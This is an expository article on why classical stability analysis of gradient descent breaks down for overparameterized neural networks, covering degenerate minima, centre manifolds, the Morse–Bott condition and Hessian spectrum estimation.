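# Why classical stability analysis fails on the loss landscapes of overparameterized neural networks

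## What classical stability analysis says and what it assumes

Stability analysis, a part of dynamical systems theory, determines whether a system at rest returns to that state after a small disturbance. Applied to neural networks, it asks whether training that has come close to a good solution will settle there. The classical method replaces the function that training minimizes with a quadratic approximation near the solution, then uses a few numbers to determine whether training settles. This works when the problem has a single best solution and the training steps are small. Modern neural networks usually meet neither condition, because they have many more parameters than their training data can determine and practitioners train them with large steps.

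### Loss, gradient descent and curvature

A neural network computes an output from an input using a long list θ of D adjustable numbers, called weights. The training set contains N examples, each pairing an input with a target, the q numbers the network should output for it. The loss L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual loss for regression, which is half the squared distance between output and target, averaged over the examples. This loss is never negative, and it is zero only when the network reproduces every target exactly.

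Reproducing every target means satisfying qN equations in D unknowns. Chemnitz and colleagues call the problem overdetermined when D is smaller than qN and overparameterized when D is larger. An overdetermined problem generically has no exact solution, only one best compromise. An overparameterized problem can have infinitely many exact solutions, just as one linear equation in two unknowns is solved by every point on a line. Even quite small networks can be overparameterized. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a plain network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 small colour images in ten classes. The network has about 656,000 weights, far more than the 50,000 equations its training set imposes.

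Gradient descent is the simplest way to lower the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight and points in the direction of steepest increase, so the method steps the opposite way:

θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η > 0 sets the length of the step. The method goes back to Cauchy, almost two centuries ago (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026, *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima*). Most practical training estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, but the basic classical analysis concerns the version that uses all the training examples.

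Stability depends on the second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian H is the D-by-D matrix of these derivatives, with one entry for each pair of weights. Because H is symmetric, it has D mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and it multiplies each one by a number, its eigenvalue. At a minimum, the cross-section of the loss surface along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is, to second order, the parabola ½λs², where s is the distance from the minimum, so λ is the curvature in that direction. Cohen and colleagues use "sharpness" only for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, although other authors have used it for several related quantities.

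### The multiplier and the threshold 2/η

The update rule maps one set of weights to another, and training applies this map repeatedly. At a minimum θ*, the gradient is zero, so the map returns θ* unchanged and θ* is a fixed point. Whether training can settle at θ* depends on what the map does to weights near it.

Take a single weight and a loss that is exactly quadratic, L(s) = ½λs², with s the displacement from the minimum. The derivative is λs, and one step gives

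s → s − ηλs = (1 − ηλ)s

After t steps the displacement is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value, so whether it shrinks or grows depends on the size of the multiplier 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is between −1 and 0, and the weight crosses the minimum at every step but ends closer to it each time. If ηλ exceeds 2, the weight still crosses the minimum at every step but ends farther away each time. Gradient descent therefore diverges when the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, the stability threshold. Negative curvature makes the multiplier greater than 1 at every learning rate, so gradient descent always moves away along such a direction.

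The threshold arises because the step is finite. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, equates the calculation with the textbook analysis of Euler's method, which approximates the differential equation du/dt = −λu in steps of length η. The exact solution decays for every positive λ, so any overshoot comes from the finite steps.

With many weights, a quadratic loss separates into one-dimensional problems, one along each eigenvector, and each coordinate evolves independently with its own multiplier. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two weights and curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold is about 22.2 and the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, so both displacements shrink. At η = 0.11, the threshold falls to about 18.2 and the multipliers become −1.2 and 0.89. The gentle direction now converges slightly faster, but the displacement in the steep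 direction grows by a fifth at each step, which is about sixfold in ten steps and nine-thousandfold in fifty. One direction past the threshold is enough to make the whole run diverge, which is why the sharpness gets so much attention. The example also shows why someone would train close to the threshold. At η = 0.09, the gentle direction needs about 24 steps to shrink tenfold, and a smaller learning rate would slow it down.

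Variants of gradient descent have their own stability thresholds. Momentum methods add a fraction β of the previous step to the next one, and Cohen and colleagues give the thresholds as (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak's version and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov's. At β = 0.9, these are 3.8/η and roughly 1.36/η.

The descent lemma, another classical argument, gives the same number without reference to any particular minimum. If the curvature never exceeds some bound M, one step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηM/2) times the squared length of the gradient, which is positive as long as η is below 2/M. Textbook convergence proofs rely on this guarantee. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the traditional recommendation for convex losses, whose curvature is never negative, is η = 1/M. The guarantee requires the bound M to hold everywhere that training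 might go.

### From quadratics to other losses

No neural network has a quadratic loss. Near a minimum, though, every smooth loss looks approximately quadratic, and for a small displacement δ the update map takes the form

θ* + δ → θ* + (I − ηH)δ + remainder

where I is the identity matrix and the remainder shrinks faster than δ does. The eigenvalues of I − ηH are the multipliers 1 − ηλ, one for each eigenvalue of the Hessian. Whether the remainder can overturn what the multipliers predict is the subject of the linearization theorem. Megretski (2003), in the MIT lecture notes *Local Behavior at Equilibria*, credits the version for differential equations to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov and gives the version for repeated maps alongside it. For an isolated fixed point, one with no other fixed point in some neighbourhood around it, the cases are these:

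- If every multiplier lies inside the unit circle (modulus below 1), the fixed point attracts all nearby starting points, and the distance to it shrinks at least exponentially.
- If at least one multiplier lies outside the unit circle, the fixed point is unstable: some starting points arbitrarily close to it eventually leave a fixed neighbourhood around it.
- If the largest modulus is exactly 1, the multipliers do not settle the question.

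The stability condition uses the unit circle because the multipliers of a general map can be complex. The Hessian is symmetric, so the multipliers of gradient descent are real and can meet the circle only at 1, where the curvature is zero, and at −1, where the curvature is 2/η.

To prove instability, a course handout from Ohio State University, *Discrete Counter Part of Proposition 6.2.1* (2025), splits the displacement into a part along the expanding directions and a part along all the others. Close to the fixed point, the remainder is a tiny fraction of the displacement. If the expanding part starts larger than the other part, the difference between them grows by at least a constant factor greater than 1 at each step, so the displacement cannot stay small.

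That argument shows only that some starting points escape. Chemnitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for gradient descent. If a minimum with strictly positive curvatures has a multiplier outside the unit circle, the set of starting points from which gradient descent stays nearby and converges to it has zero volume. Under a further condition, which the update map generically satisfies, the set of all starting points that converge to the minimum also has zero volume, so training from random initial weights reaches such a minimum with probability zero.

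Linear analysis leaves the borderline case open because stability there depends on the higher-order terms. Megretski's example is the equation dx/dt = αx + βx³ with α = 0, and it carries over to gradient descent on the one-weight loss −βx⁴/4, for which the map is x → x + ηβx³. At x = 0, the second derivative of this loss is zero and the multiplier is 1 for every β. Nearby weights converge to zero more slowly than any exponential if β is negative, move away if β is positive, and stay where they are if β is zero. The linear part is the same in all three cases, so its eigenvalues cannot distinguish them.

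### Four premises

The classical argument is still routinely used. *On the stability of learning* (2026) studies networks that receive gradient signals only sporadically. It analyzes a linear model and extends the result to nonlinear networks, arguing that gradient descent is approximately linear near a stable minimum with a positive definite Hessian (all eigenvalues above zero). To check this, the paper trains a two-layer network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network, starting near the teacher's weights. It uses the Hessian at the teacher's weights to estimate how often gradients must arrive for learning to be stable. When they arrived less often than that, the loss blew up. The experiment starts near a known minimum, where the classical argument should be most reliable.

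Spelled out, the argument rests on four premises:

1. The minimum is isolated.
2. No multiplier has modulus 1.
3. The iterates stay close enough to the minimum for the higher-order terms to be negligible.
4. The curvature stays constant while training runs.

In overparameterized networks, premises 1 and 2 fail because minima are degenerate, meaning that the Hessian has zero eigenvalues there. Each equation the weights must satisfy removes one degree of freedom, leaving D − qN. More precisely, Chemnitz and colleagues state that for almost every training set, the zero-loss weights, if any exist, form a smooth set of dimension D − qN. Every such solution has others arbitrarily close to it.

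For a squared loss at an exact solution, MacDonald and Vidal write the Hessian as H = JᵀJ, up to a constant factor if the loss is an average. Here J is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. J has only qN rows, so H has at least D − qN zero eigenvalues, and each produces a multiplier of exactly 1. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, uses this property to separate the textbook case of an isolated minimum from the general case. For the image network with 656,000 weights and 50,000 equations, at least 92% of the multipliers at any exact solution equal 1.

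Premises 3 and 4 are about the path of training, and large steps violate them. Instability in the linearization theorem means only that the weights leave a small neighbourhood. Where they go next depends on parts of the loss that the quadratic approximation omits. Farid gives a one-weight example, the double-well loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has minima at u = 1 and u = −1 with curvature 2. At η = 1.05, ηλ is 2.1, so the quadratic approximation predicts divergence. On the actual loss, weights that start near u = 1 end up alternating between about 0.87 and 1.09.

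Contrary to the assumption of constant curvature, Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of networks during training and found that it tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there while the loss falls unevenly. They named this regime the edge of stability. MacDonald and Vidal observe that deep learning typically violates both convexity and the condition η < 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature, yet gradient descent often still reaches a global minimum.

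### A model with two weights

All four failures already occur in a loss with two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

One can read it as the smallest possible two-layer network, which multiplies its input by x and then by y. The training set is a single example with input 1 and target 1. Two weights have to satisfy only one equation, so the problem is overparameterized. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) analyses a broader family, in which the loss is any smooth function of the product xy. Wang and colleagues treat the squared loss with x and y as vectors.

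The loss is zero wherever xy = 1, so the minima form a hyperbola with one branch through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1). Doubling x and halving y leaves the product unchanged, so one can move along a branch without changing the network's output for any input. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of isolated minima to this rescaling, which commonly used networks also allow.

The Hessian takes two lines to work out. The second derivative with respect to x is y², the one with respect to y is x², and the mixed derivative is 2xy − 1, which equals 1 on the hyperbola. The determinant there is x²y² − 1 = 0 and the trace is x² + y². Since the eigenvalues of a matrix multiply to its determinant and add up to its trace, they are

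x² + y² and 0

The eigenvector for the eigenvalue x² + y² is (y, x), which is perpendicular to the hyperbola, and the eigenvector for 0 is (x, −y), which is tangent to it. The sharpness is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it equals 2. It is 4.25 at (2, ½) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1), and it grows without limit along the branches, even though all these minima give the same function. The curvature therefore has no upper bound M over the whole plane, so the descent lemma doesn't provide a learning rate that is guaranteed to work everywhere.

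The multipliers at a minimum are 1 − η(x² + y²) and 1. Where x² + y² exceeds 2/η, the linearization theorem still proves instability. Everywhere else on the hyperbola, the theorem is inconclusive because one multiplier is 1, even at (1, 1) with a tiny learning rate. Determining stability at these points requires a definition made for a continuum of minima.

The curvature can change substantially in a single step. Suppose gradient descent starts at (2, 0.6), close to the minimum (2, ½), with η = 0.5 and hence a stability threshold of 4. The sharpness there is about 4.48, so under the quadratic approximation at that point, oscillations would grow forever. The first step carries the weights across the hyperbola to (1.94, 0.4), and the error in the product xy grows from 0.2 to 0.224. But the sharpness at the new point is about 3.85, which is below the threshold.

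## Zero eigenvalues and flat directions are different things

At every minimum of the two-weight model, one multiplier equals 1, so the linearization theorem can't establish stability there. The zero eigenvalue in that model arises because the loss is exactly constant along the hyperbola. Other losses have zero eigenvalues without any such flat direction. A zero eigenvalue means only that the quadratic term of the loss vanishes in some direction. The loss's behavior in that direction depends on higher-order terms, which the Hessian does not contain.

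### Three losses with the same Hessian

Compare x²/2, x²/2 + y⁴ and x²/2 − y⁴ at the origin. All three have zero gradient there. All three also have the same Hessian, with eigenvalue 1 along the x-axis and 0 along the y-axis, because the second derivative of y⁴ is 12y², which vanishes at y = 0. The multipliers of gradient descent are therefore 1 − η and 1 in every case, but the losses behave differently:

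- x²/2 does not depend on y. Its minima fill the y-axis, and a weight displaced along that line stays where it is.
- x²/2 + y⁴ has one isolated minimum. A step takes y to y − 4ηy³, so small displacements shrink.
- x²/2 − y⁴ has a saddle. A step takes y to y + 4ηy³, so gradient descent moves away.

A flat direction at a minimum always produces a zero eigenvalue. Rebjock and Boumal (2023) explain in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* that the gradient is zero everywhere on a continuous set of minima, so the Hessian times any vector tangent to the set, which is the gradient's rate of change in that direction, is also zero. The converse is false, since the Hessian of x²/2 + y⁴ has a zero eigenvalue at the origin even though the function increases in every direction from there.

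Away from minima, a flat direction need not produce a zero eigenvalue either. Take a curve γ(t) along which the loss is constant and differentiate L(γ(t)) twice:

γ′ᵀHγ′ + ∇L·γ″ = 0

The curvature of the loss along the tangent γ′ is therefore −∇L·γ″. If the gradient is nonzero and the curve bends, this curvature is usually nonzero. In the two-weight model, the loss is 0.02 everywhere on the curve xy = 1.2, but the Hessian at the point (2, 0.6) on that curve has eigenvalues of about 4.48 and −0.12.

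The isolated minimum of x²/2 + y⁴ does attract nearby weights, but slowly. The calculation is simplest for the one-weight loss y⁴/4, whose gradient is y³. For small learning rates, gradient descent closely follows the differential equation dy/dt = −y³, called gradient flow, where t is the number of steps times η. The rate of change of 1/y² is −2y⁻³ · dy/dt, which equals 2, so

1/y(t)² = 1/y(0)² + 2t

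On the quartic loss, y is close to 1/√(2t) after a long time, and the loss is close to 1/(16t²), wherever y started. On the quadratic loss y²/2, y decays as e⁻ᵗ. Starting from y = 1, y reaches 0.1 at t = 2.3 on the quadratic loss and at t = 49.5 on the quartic. It reaches 0.01 at t = 4.6 on the quadratic loss and at t ≈ 5,000 on the quartic.

In optimization, exponential decay of the error is called "linear convergence", because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line, and anything slower is called "sublinear". Rebjock and Boumal point out that degenerate minima also slow Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian and normally converges faster than exponentially. On y⁴/4, each Newton step multiplies y by 2/3, so convergence is only linear.

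The same power law appears in matrix sensing, a learning problem in which a matrix of rank r is recovered from linear measurements by fitting a product XXᵀ, where X has k columns. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (2023) compares k = r with k > r. When k = r, randomly initialized gradient descent converges exponentially in the number of steps T. When k > r, earlier work had shown that the error falls at least as fast as 1/T², and the paper proves that it falls no faster. A two-by-two example suggests why. Suppose the target is diagonal with entries 1 and 0, and X is diagonal with entries 1 and u. Then XXᵀ differs from the target by u² in one entry, so the squared error is u⁴. The extra column makes the minimum quartic instead of quadratic, and gradient descent reduces a quartic loss at the rate 1/T².

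### Centre manifolds

The centre manifold theorem applies when some multipliers have modulus exactly 1 and the rest have modulus less than 1. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) states the version for repeated maps. A smooth surface called the centre manifold runs through the fixed point, with one dimension for each multiplier of modulus 1. It is tangent to the corresponding eigenvectors, and weights that start on it stay on it as long as they remain near the fixed point. Weights that start elsewhere nearby approach it exponentially fast, as the linear part predicts. Whether the fixed point is stable is then determined by the motion along the surface, which depends on higher-order terms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Centre manifold* entry, a fixed point can have several centre manifolds, but they all give equivalent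 dynamics.

For x²/2 + y⁴ and x²/2 − y⁴ the centre manifold is simply the y-axis. In general it bends, and ignoring the bend can reverse the answer. The lecture notes UBC's *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 25* (2023) give this example:

dx₁/dt = x₁³ − x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2x₁²

The linear part makes x₂ decay quickly but doesn't determine whether x₁ grows or decays. Because x₂ settles near 2x₁², we can substitute that value to get dx₁/dt = −x₁³, so the origin is stable. Setting x₂ to zero instead gives dx₁/dt = x₁³, which incorrectly predicts that x₁ grows.

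The same mistake is possible with a loss function. Take L = x²/2 − xy² + y⁴/4, whose Hessian at the origin again has eigenvalues 1 and 0. The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue points along the y-axis, where the loss rises as y⁴/4. Along the parabola x = y², however, the loss equals −y⁴/4, so the origin is a saddle. Someone who plotted the loss only along the zero eigenvector could therefore mistake the saddle for a minimum.

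In the two-weight model, the centre manifold at a minimum whose sharpness is below 2/η is the hyperbola. Every point on it is a fixed point, so there is no motion along it. Nearby weights converge exponentially to a point on the hyperbola that depends on where they started.

In *Theory of Deep Learning III*, Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) applied the theorem to deep network training. They assumed, citing experience with training, that the centre manifold is not unstable, and concluded that a zero-loss minimum of the squared loss is "locally quadratic and degenerate". Zero eigenvalues do not establish this. Because the squared loss is never negative, a zero-loss point cannot be a saddle like that of x²/2 − y⁴, but the loss there can still behave like x²/2 + y⁴, which has a zero Hessian eigenvalue at the origin but no flat direction.

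To test their picture, they trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, until it classified every training image correctly. After every 100 passes through the data, they added random noise to each layer's weights, with a quarter of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. The training loss returned to its earlier level each time, while the norm of the weights and the test loss kept growing. One would expect this if the noise moved the weights along flat directions. The result doesn't rule out quartic directions, though, because weights displaced along those might take far longer than 100 passes to return.

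### Flat directions from counting equations

Flat directions at zero loss come from having more weights than equations. The same count also bounds the rank of the Hessian, and the bound is easy to derive. Let r(θ) be the vector of residuals, the qN differences between the network's outputs and their targets, and take the squared loss L = ½|r|². Averaging over the examples would only rescale it. With J the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, the gradient is Jᵀr. Differentiating once more with the product rule gives

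H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ

At zero loss every residual is zero, so the Hessian H reduces to its Gauss–Newton term JᵀJ. For any direction v, vᵀJᵀJv equals |Jv|², so Hv = 0 exactly when Jv = 0. The eigenvectors of H with eigenvalue zero are therefore the directions in which no output on the training set changes to first order. H also has the same rank as J, which is at most qN, the number of rows of J.

The bound concerns only second derivatives, but Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proves that the flat directions exist. For a network with n weights, smooth outputs and d scalar constraints, the set of zero-loss weights is generically a smooth manifold of dimension n − d, which is the same as the earlier D − qN. The zero-loss set consists of the solutions of r(θ) = 0. If J has full rank at every solution, the implicit function theorem expresses d of the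 weights locally as smooth functions of the other n − d, which are free. If J loses rank at some solution, Cooper shifts the targets slightly, which is why the theorem says "generically". By Sard's theorem, the targets for which J loses rank at a solution have zero volume, so an arbitrarily small shift is enough.

When J has full rank, the Hessian has exactly d positive eigenvalues, and all of its n − d zero eigenvalues belong to flat directions. MacDonald and Vidal assume full rank, so the zero eigenvectors at each minimum span the tangent space of the manifold.

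Cooper's dimension theorem allows the zero-loss set to be empty, so a separate argument has to show that solutions exist. Cooper constructs a solution for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted input, must be zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. Projecting the examples onto a suitable line puts them in order, and the neurons' thresholds can then be placed between successive examples so that neuron j responds only to example j and those after it. The matrix of responses is triangular with nonzero diagonal entries, so a linear system can be solved for output weights that fit every target. The smoothness assumption excludes the widely used ReLU activation, which has a corner at zero, but a smoothed version satisfies it.

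The loss can be non-convex near a minimum even when the minimum has many flat directions. Off the manifold the residuals are nonzero, so the second term of the split no longer vanishes. In the two-weight model, write e = xy − 1 for the error. The determinant of the Hessian is −e(2 + 3e), which is negative for every positive e. The Hessian therefore has a negative eigenvalue just beyond the hyperbola, however close to it. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) argues that in overparameterized problems the loss is generally not convex in any neighbourhood of a zero-loss minimum.

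### Flat directions from symmetry

Symmetry produces flat directions at any value of the loss. In the two-weight model, the rescaling of x and y leaves the loss unchanged at every point of the plane, not only at the minima. Rebjock and Boumal describe the matrix version, in which a model depends on two matrices only through the product LRᵀ. Replacing L by LA⁻¹ and R by RAᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. If L and R each have r columns, A has r² free entries.

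Swapping two neurons also leaves a network's function unchanged, but the weights jump to a different point in weight space, so swaps alone produce separate copies of a minimum. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) show in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* how one surplus neuron joins these copies into a continuous set. They consider a two-layer network with output Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where σ is the activation function and wᵢ and aᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i.

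Suppose one neuron, with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, fits the data exactly, and a second neuron has incoming weights w′ and outgoing weight 0. The second neuron contributes nothing to the output, so w′ can take any value. Once w′ has moved to w, both neurons compute the same thing and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so the weight a can pass gradually from the first neuron to the second. The first neuron then has outgoing weight 0 and its incoming weights are free to move, so the two neurons have exchanged roles along a path of constant loss.

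For larger networks, Şimşek and colleagues count the affine subspaces of minima (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional analogues) that splitting and silencing neurons create. If a task needs three neurons and the network has four, there are 60 of these subspaces. In 24 of them one neuron has outgoing weight 0, and in 36 two neurons share the same incoming weights. A path of minima from one subspace to another passes through a point where subspaces cross, and the set of minima is not a smooth manifold there.

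### The Morse–Bott condition

Most theory about continuous sets of minima assumes that every zero eigenvalue comes from a flat direction. The Morse–Bott condition makes this precise. In Rebjock and Boumal's definition, the minima near a given point must form a smooth manifold, and the directions in which the Hessian vanishes must be exactly the manifold's tangent directions. The curvature is then positive in every normal direction. The loss x²/2 meets the condition, but x²/2 + y⁴ does not, because its only minimum is a single point with no tangent directions, yet the Hessian there has a zero eigenvalue.

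The two-weight model satisfies this condition everywhere on the hyperbola xy = 1, because the Hessian at each minimum has only one zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is tangent to the curve.

Changing the target from 1 to 0 gives the loss ½(xy)², whose minima are the points on the two axes. At a point (a, 0) away from the origin, the eigenvalues are 0 along the axis and a² across it, so the condition holds. It fails at the origin, where the minima do not form a manifold because the axes cross, and where all second derivatives are zero. On the diagonals x = y and x = −y, gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −x³, the equation of the quartic loss, and approaches the origin by the same power law. From any other starting point, x² − y² is nonzero and the flow preserves it, so the weights converge to a point on an axis away from the origin. They do so exponentially at the rate |x² − y²|, which approaches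 zero as the starting point approaches a diagonal.

Cooper's small shift of the targets repairs the cross but has limited practical value. With target ε instead of 0, the minima form a smooth hyperbola and the Morse–Bott condition holds everywhere, but the normal curvature at the points nearest the origin is only 2ε. When ε is tiny, training near those points takes a very long time to show any exponential convergence. A generic result guarantees that the normal curvatures are positive but gives no positive lower bound on them.

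Rebjock and Boumal prove that, for twice continuously differentiable losses, the Morse–Bott condition is locally equivalent to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

L − L* ≤ |∇L|² / (2μ)

for some μ > 0, where L* is the minimal loss. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², which the inequality makes at least 2μ(L − L*). Exponential convergence follows. For y⁴/4, the loss divided by the squared gradient is 1/(4y²), which grows without bound near the minimum, so no μ works. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2025) traces the slow convergence with surplus columns to the failure of this inequality.

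Several results in later sections need the condition. Gan assumes it in a theorem on convergence at the stability threshold. Chemnitz and colleagues use it in their stability test for minima on a continuum, which examines only the multipliers in normal directions. MacDonald and Vidal derive it from the full rank of J in their analysis of large steps. Some results on faster optimizers also need it, such as the convergence rate for Nesterov's momentum method in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions* (2026).

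Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, found that whether this holds for neural networks can differ between parts of the same zero-loss set. Their example fits the function āe^(w̄·x) with two exponential neurons, a₁e^(w₁·x) + a₂e^(w₂·x), on two-dimensional inputs, which gives six weights. The weights that reproduce the target function for every input form three branches. On one branch, both neurons share the incoming weights w̄ and their outgoing weights add up to ā, so the target neuron is split in two. On each of the other two, one neuron reproduces the target function and the other has outgoing weight 0.

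With five training examples the problem is still overparameterized, and counting predicts a one-dimensional solution set. The split-neuron branch is indeed a line, which accounts for one zero eigenvalue, but the Hessian there has at least three. J has rank at most 3 because the derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are identical functions of the input, and those with respect to w₁ and w₂ are proportional to each other. The extra zero eigenvalues come from moving w₁ and w₂ in ways that cancel to first order, so the outputs change only to second order and the squared loss only to fourth order.

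Luo and colleagues prove that the Morse–Bott condition fails everywhere on this branch when there are at least five examples, and that gradient flow generically converges to it more slowly than exponentially. On the branches with a silent neuron, the condition holds almost everywhere when there are at least four examples, and convergence is exponential.

This example is consistent with Cooper's theorem, which covers generic targets. The targets here come from a function that a smaller network can represent exactly, and an arbitrarily small change to them would restore the generic case. Real data are rarely so exact, but any network with more neurons than its task needs may come close to this special case and have very small normal curvatures.

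Similar slowdowns occur with other activations. In a related problem with two student neurons and one teacher, *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) finds that the loss can grow as slowly as the cube of a small displacement, which forces the Hessian to be degenerate. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (2024) considers several ReLU neurons fitting one, a problem on which plain gradient descent converges sublinearly. A suitable adaptive step size makes convergence nearly exponential, so the slow rate depends on the algorithm as well as the loss.

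### Language models trained once through their data

The results about zero-loss manifolds do not carry over directly to a large language model trained on each piece of text once. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and every token in the text adds at least one constraint. A model with 10 billion weights and a trillion training tokens would have at least a hundred times as many constraints as weights. An overdetermined problem like this generically has no point of zero loss.

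More weights would not remove the obstacle. The same passage can continue in different ways, so no set of predictions gives every observed continuation a probability of 1. Language models also usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. This loss reaches zero only when that probability is exactly 1, which the standard output layer cannot produce with finite weights. Even for classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly, Poggio and colleagues describe the valleys of this loss as sloping slightly downward toward infinity. When training makes a single pass through the data, each batch is new, so training approximately lowers the average loss over a distribution of text rather than solving a fixed set of equations.

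When the residuals are not zero, the second term of the Gauss–Newton split need not vanish and the rank bound no longer applies, but symmetry still produces flat directions. For example, if the two-weight model is given three examples, all with input 1 but with targets 1, 2 and 3, then three equations constrain two weights and no exact solution exists. The loss is smallest wherever xy = 2, which is again a hyperbola of minima with one zero eigenvalue at each point. The same holds for any rescaling symmetry in a large model, whatever its loss.

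Zero eigenvalues without a known flat direction can also occur at positive loss. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, identifies such points in networks with at least four layers, overparameterized or not. At these points, several weight matrices are zero and the network's output is constant. All but one of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero, so second derivatives give almost no information about whether gradient descent can leave.

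Comparing the number of weights with the number of tokens is a rough guide, because many constraints may be redundant. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, instead measure the set of optimal weights directly. Their intrinsic dimension is the smallest dimension at which a random plane in weight space is certain to meet that set. If the optimal weights are the solutions of one linear equation in D weights, the intrinsic dimension is 1, however large D is. The paper derives bounds for student networks that learn from a teacher network with unlimited data, where the intrinsic dimension is still finite.

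Fine-tuning can again leave a model with far more weights than constraints, as when a model with billions of weights trains repeatedly on a few thousand short examples. With cross-entropy, however, the loss can still only approach zero. When a model makes a single pass through a large corpus, symmetry still guarantees some flat directions, but the number of other eigenvalues close to zero has to be measured.

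## What measured Hessian spectra show

Counting equations and finding symmetries gives a lower bound on the number of zero eigenvalues. To learn about the others, researchers measure the spectrum, which is the full set of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For a network with a few thousand weights, a computer can compute all the eigenvalues exactly. A network with 28 million weights has a Hessian with almost 800 trillion entries, which would fill about three petabytes of memory. At that size, researchers estimate the spectrum without storing the matrix.

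### Estimating eigenvalues without storing the matrix

The estimates rely on the Hessian-vector product Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) explains how to compute Hv exactly by taking the gradient g, forming the single number g·v with v held fixed, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights. This takes about as much computation as two gradients.

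Very large models occupy many processors at once, which makes it awkward to differentiate twice. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead compare the gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors swamp their difference.

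The Lanczos method turns these products into eigenvalue estimates. It multiplies a starting vector by H, removes the part of the result that lies along the starting vector, and rescales what remains to length 1. It then repeats the process with the new vector. After m steps, this produces m perpendicular vectors and a small m-by-m matrix T that summarizes how H acts on them. The eigenvalues of T are easy to compute. Repeated multiplication amplifies the directions of strongest curvature, so these eigenvalues approach the extremes of the spectrum first. Podorozhny uses 96 steps to find the largest and smallest eigenvalues of networks with up to 91 million weights.

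Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends the method to estimate the whole distribution of eigenvalues. The starting vector has random entries of +1 or −1, rescaled to length 1, so its squared component along any eigenvector of H averages 1/D, where D is the number of weights. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of T estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues that lie near the corresponding eigenvalue of T. Averaging over several starting vectors reduces the noise.

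Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are 0. Two Lanczos steps recover this spectrum, with about one millionth of the eigenvalues at 100 and the rest at 0. If the zeros are instead spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001, two steps still return 100 and a single value very close to 0. The method returns at most m values after m steps, and the first of them approximate the extreme eigenvalues, so a short run can't distinguish a million exact zeros from a million small numbers.

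More steps help only if rounding errors stay under control. These errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular to each other, so the method finds the same large eigenvalue again, producing copies known as ghosts. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents this, but requires keeping them all in memory. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, skipped this correction and stored only three vectors. According to Papyan, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao used it in a similar 2019 method, which meant storing 90 vectors, each as large as the network, and using ten processors. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, found several ghosts after 25 uncorrected steps on a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and recommends fewer than 20.

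Granziol's measurements of a 70-billion-weight language model show that such a run reveals little about the eigenvalues near zero. Ten steps on Wikipedia text put nearly the whole spectrum at 0.0145, while ten steps on news text put it at 0.0000011. Both values are tiny compared with the extremes, which were in the tens of thousands, but each represents billions of eigenvalues that the method did not separate. Granziol concludes that the run cannot settle whether the Hessian has many exact zeros or only many nearly flat directions.

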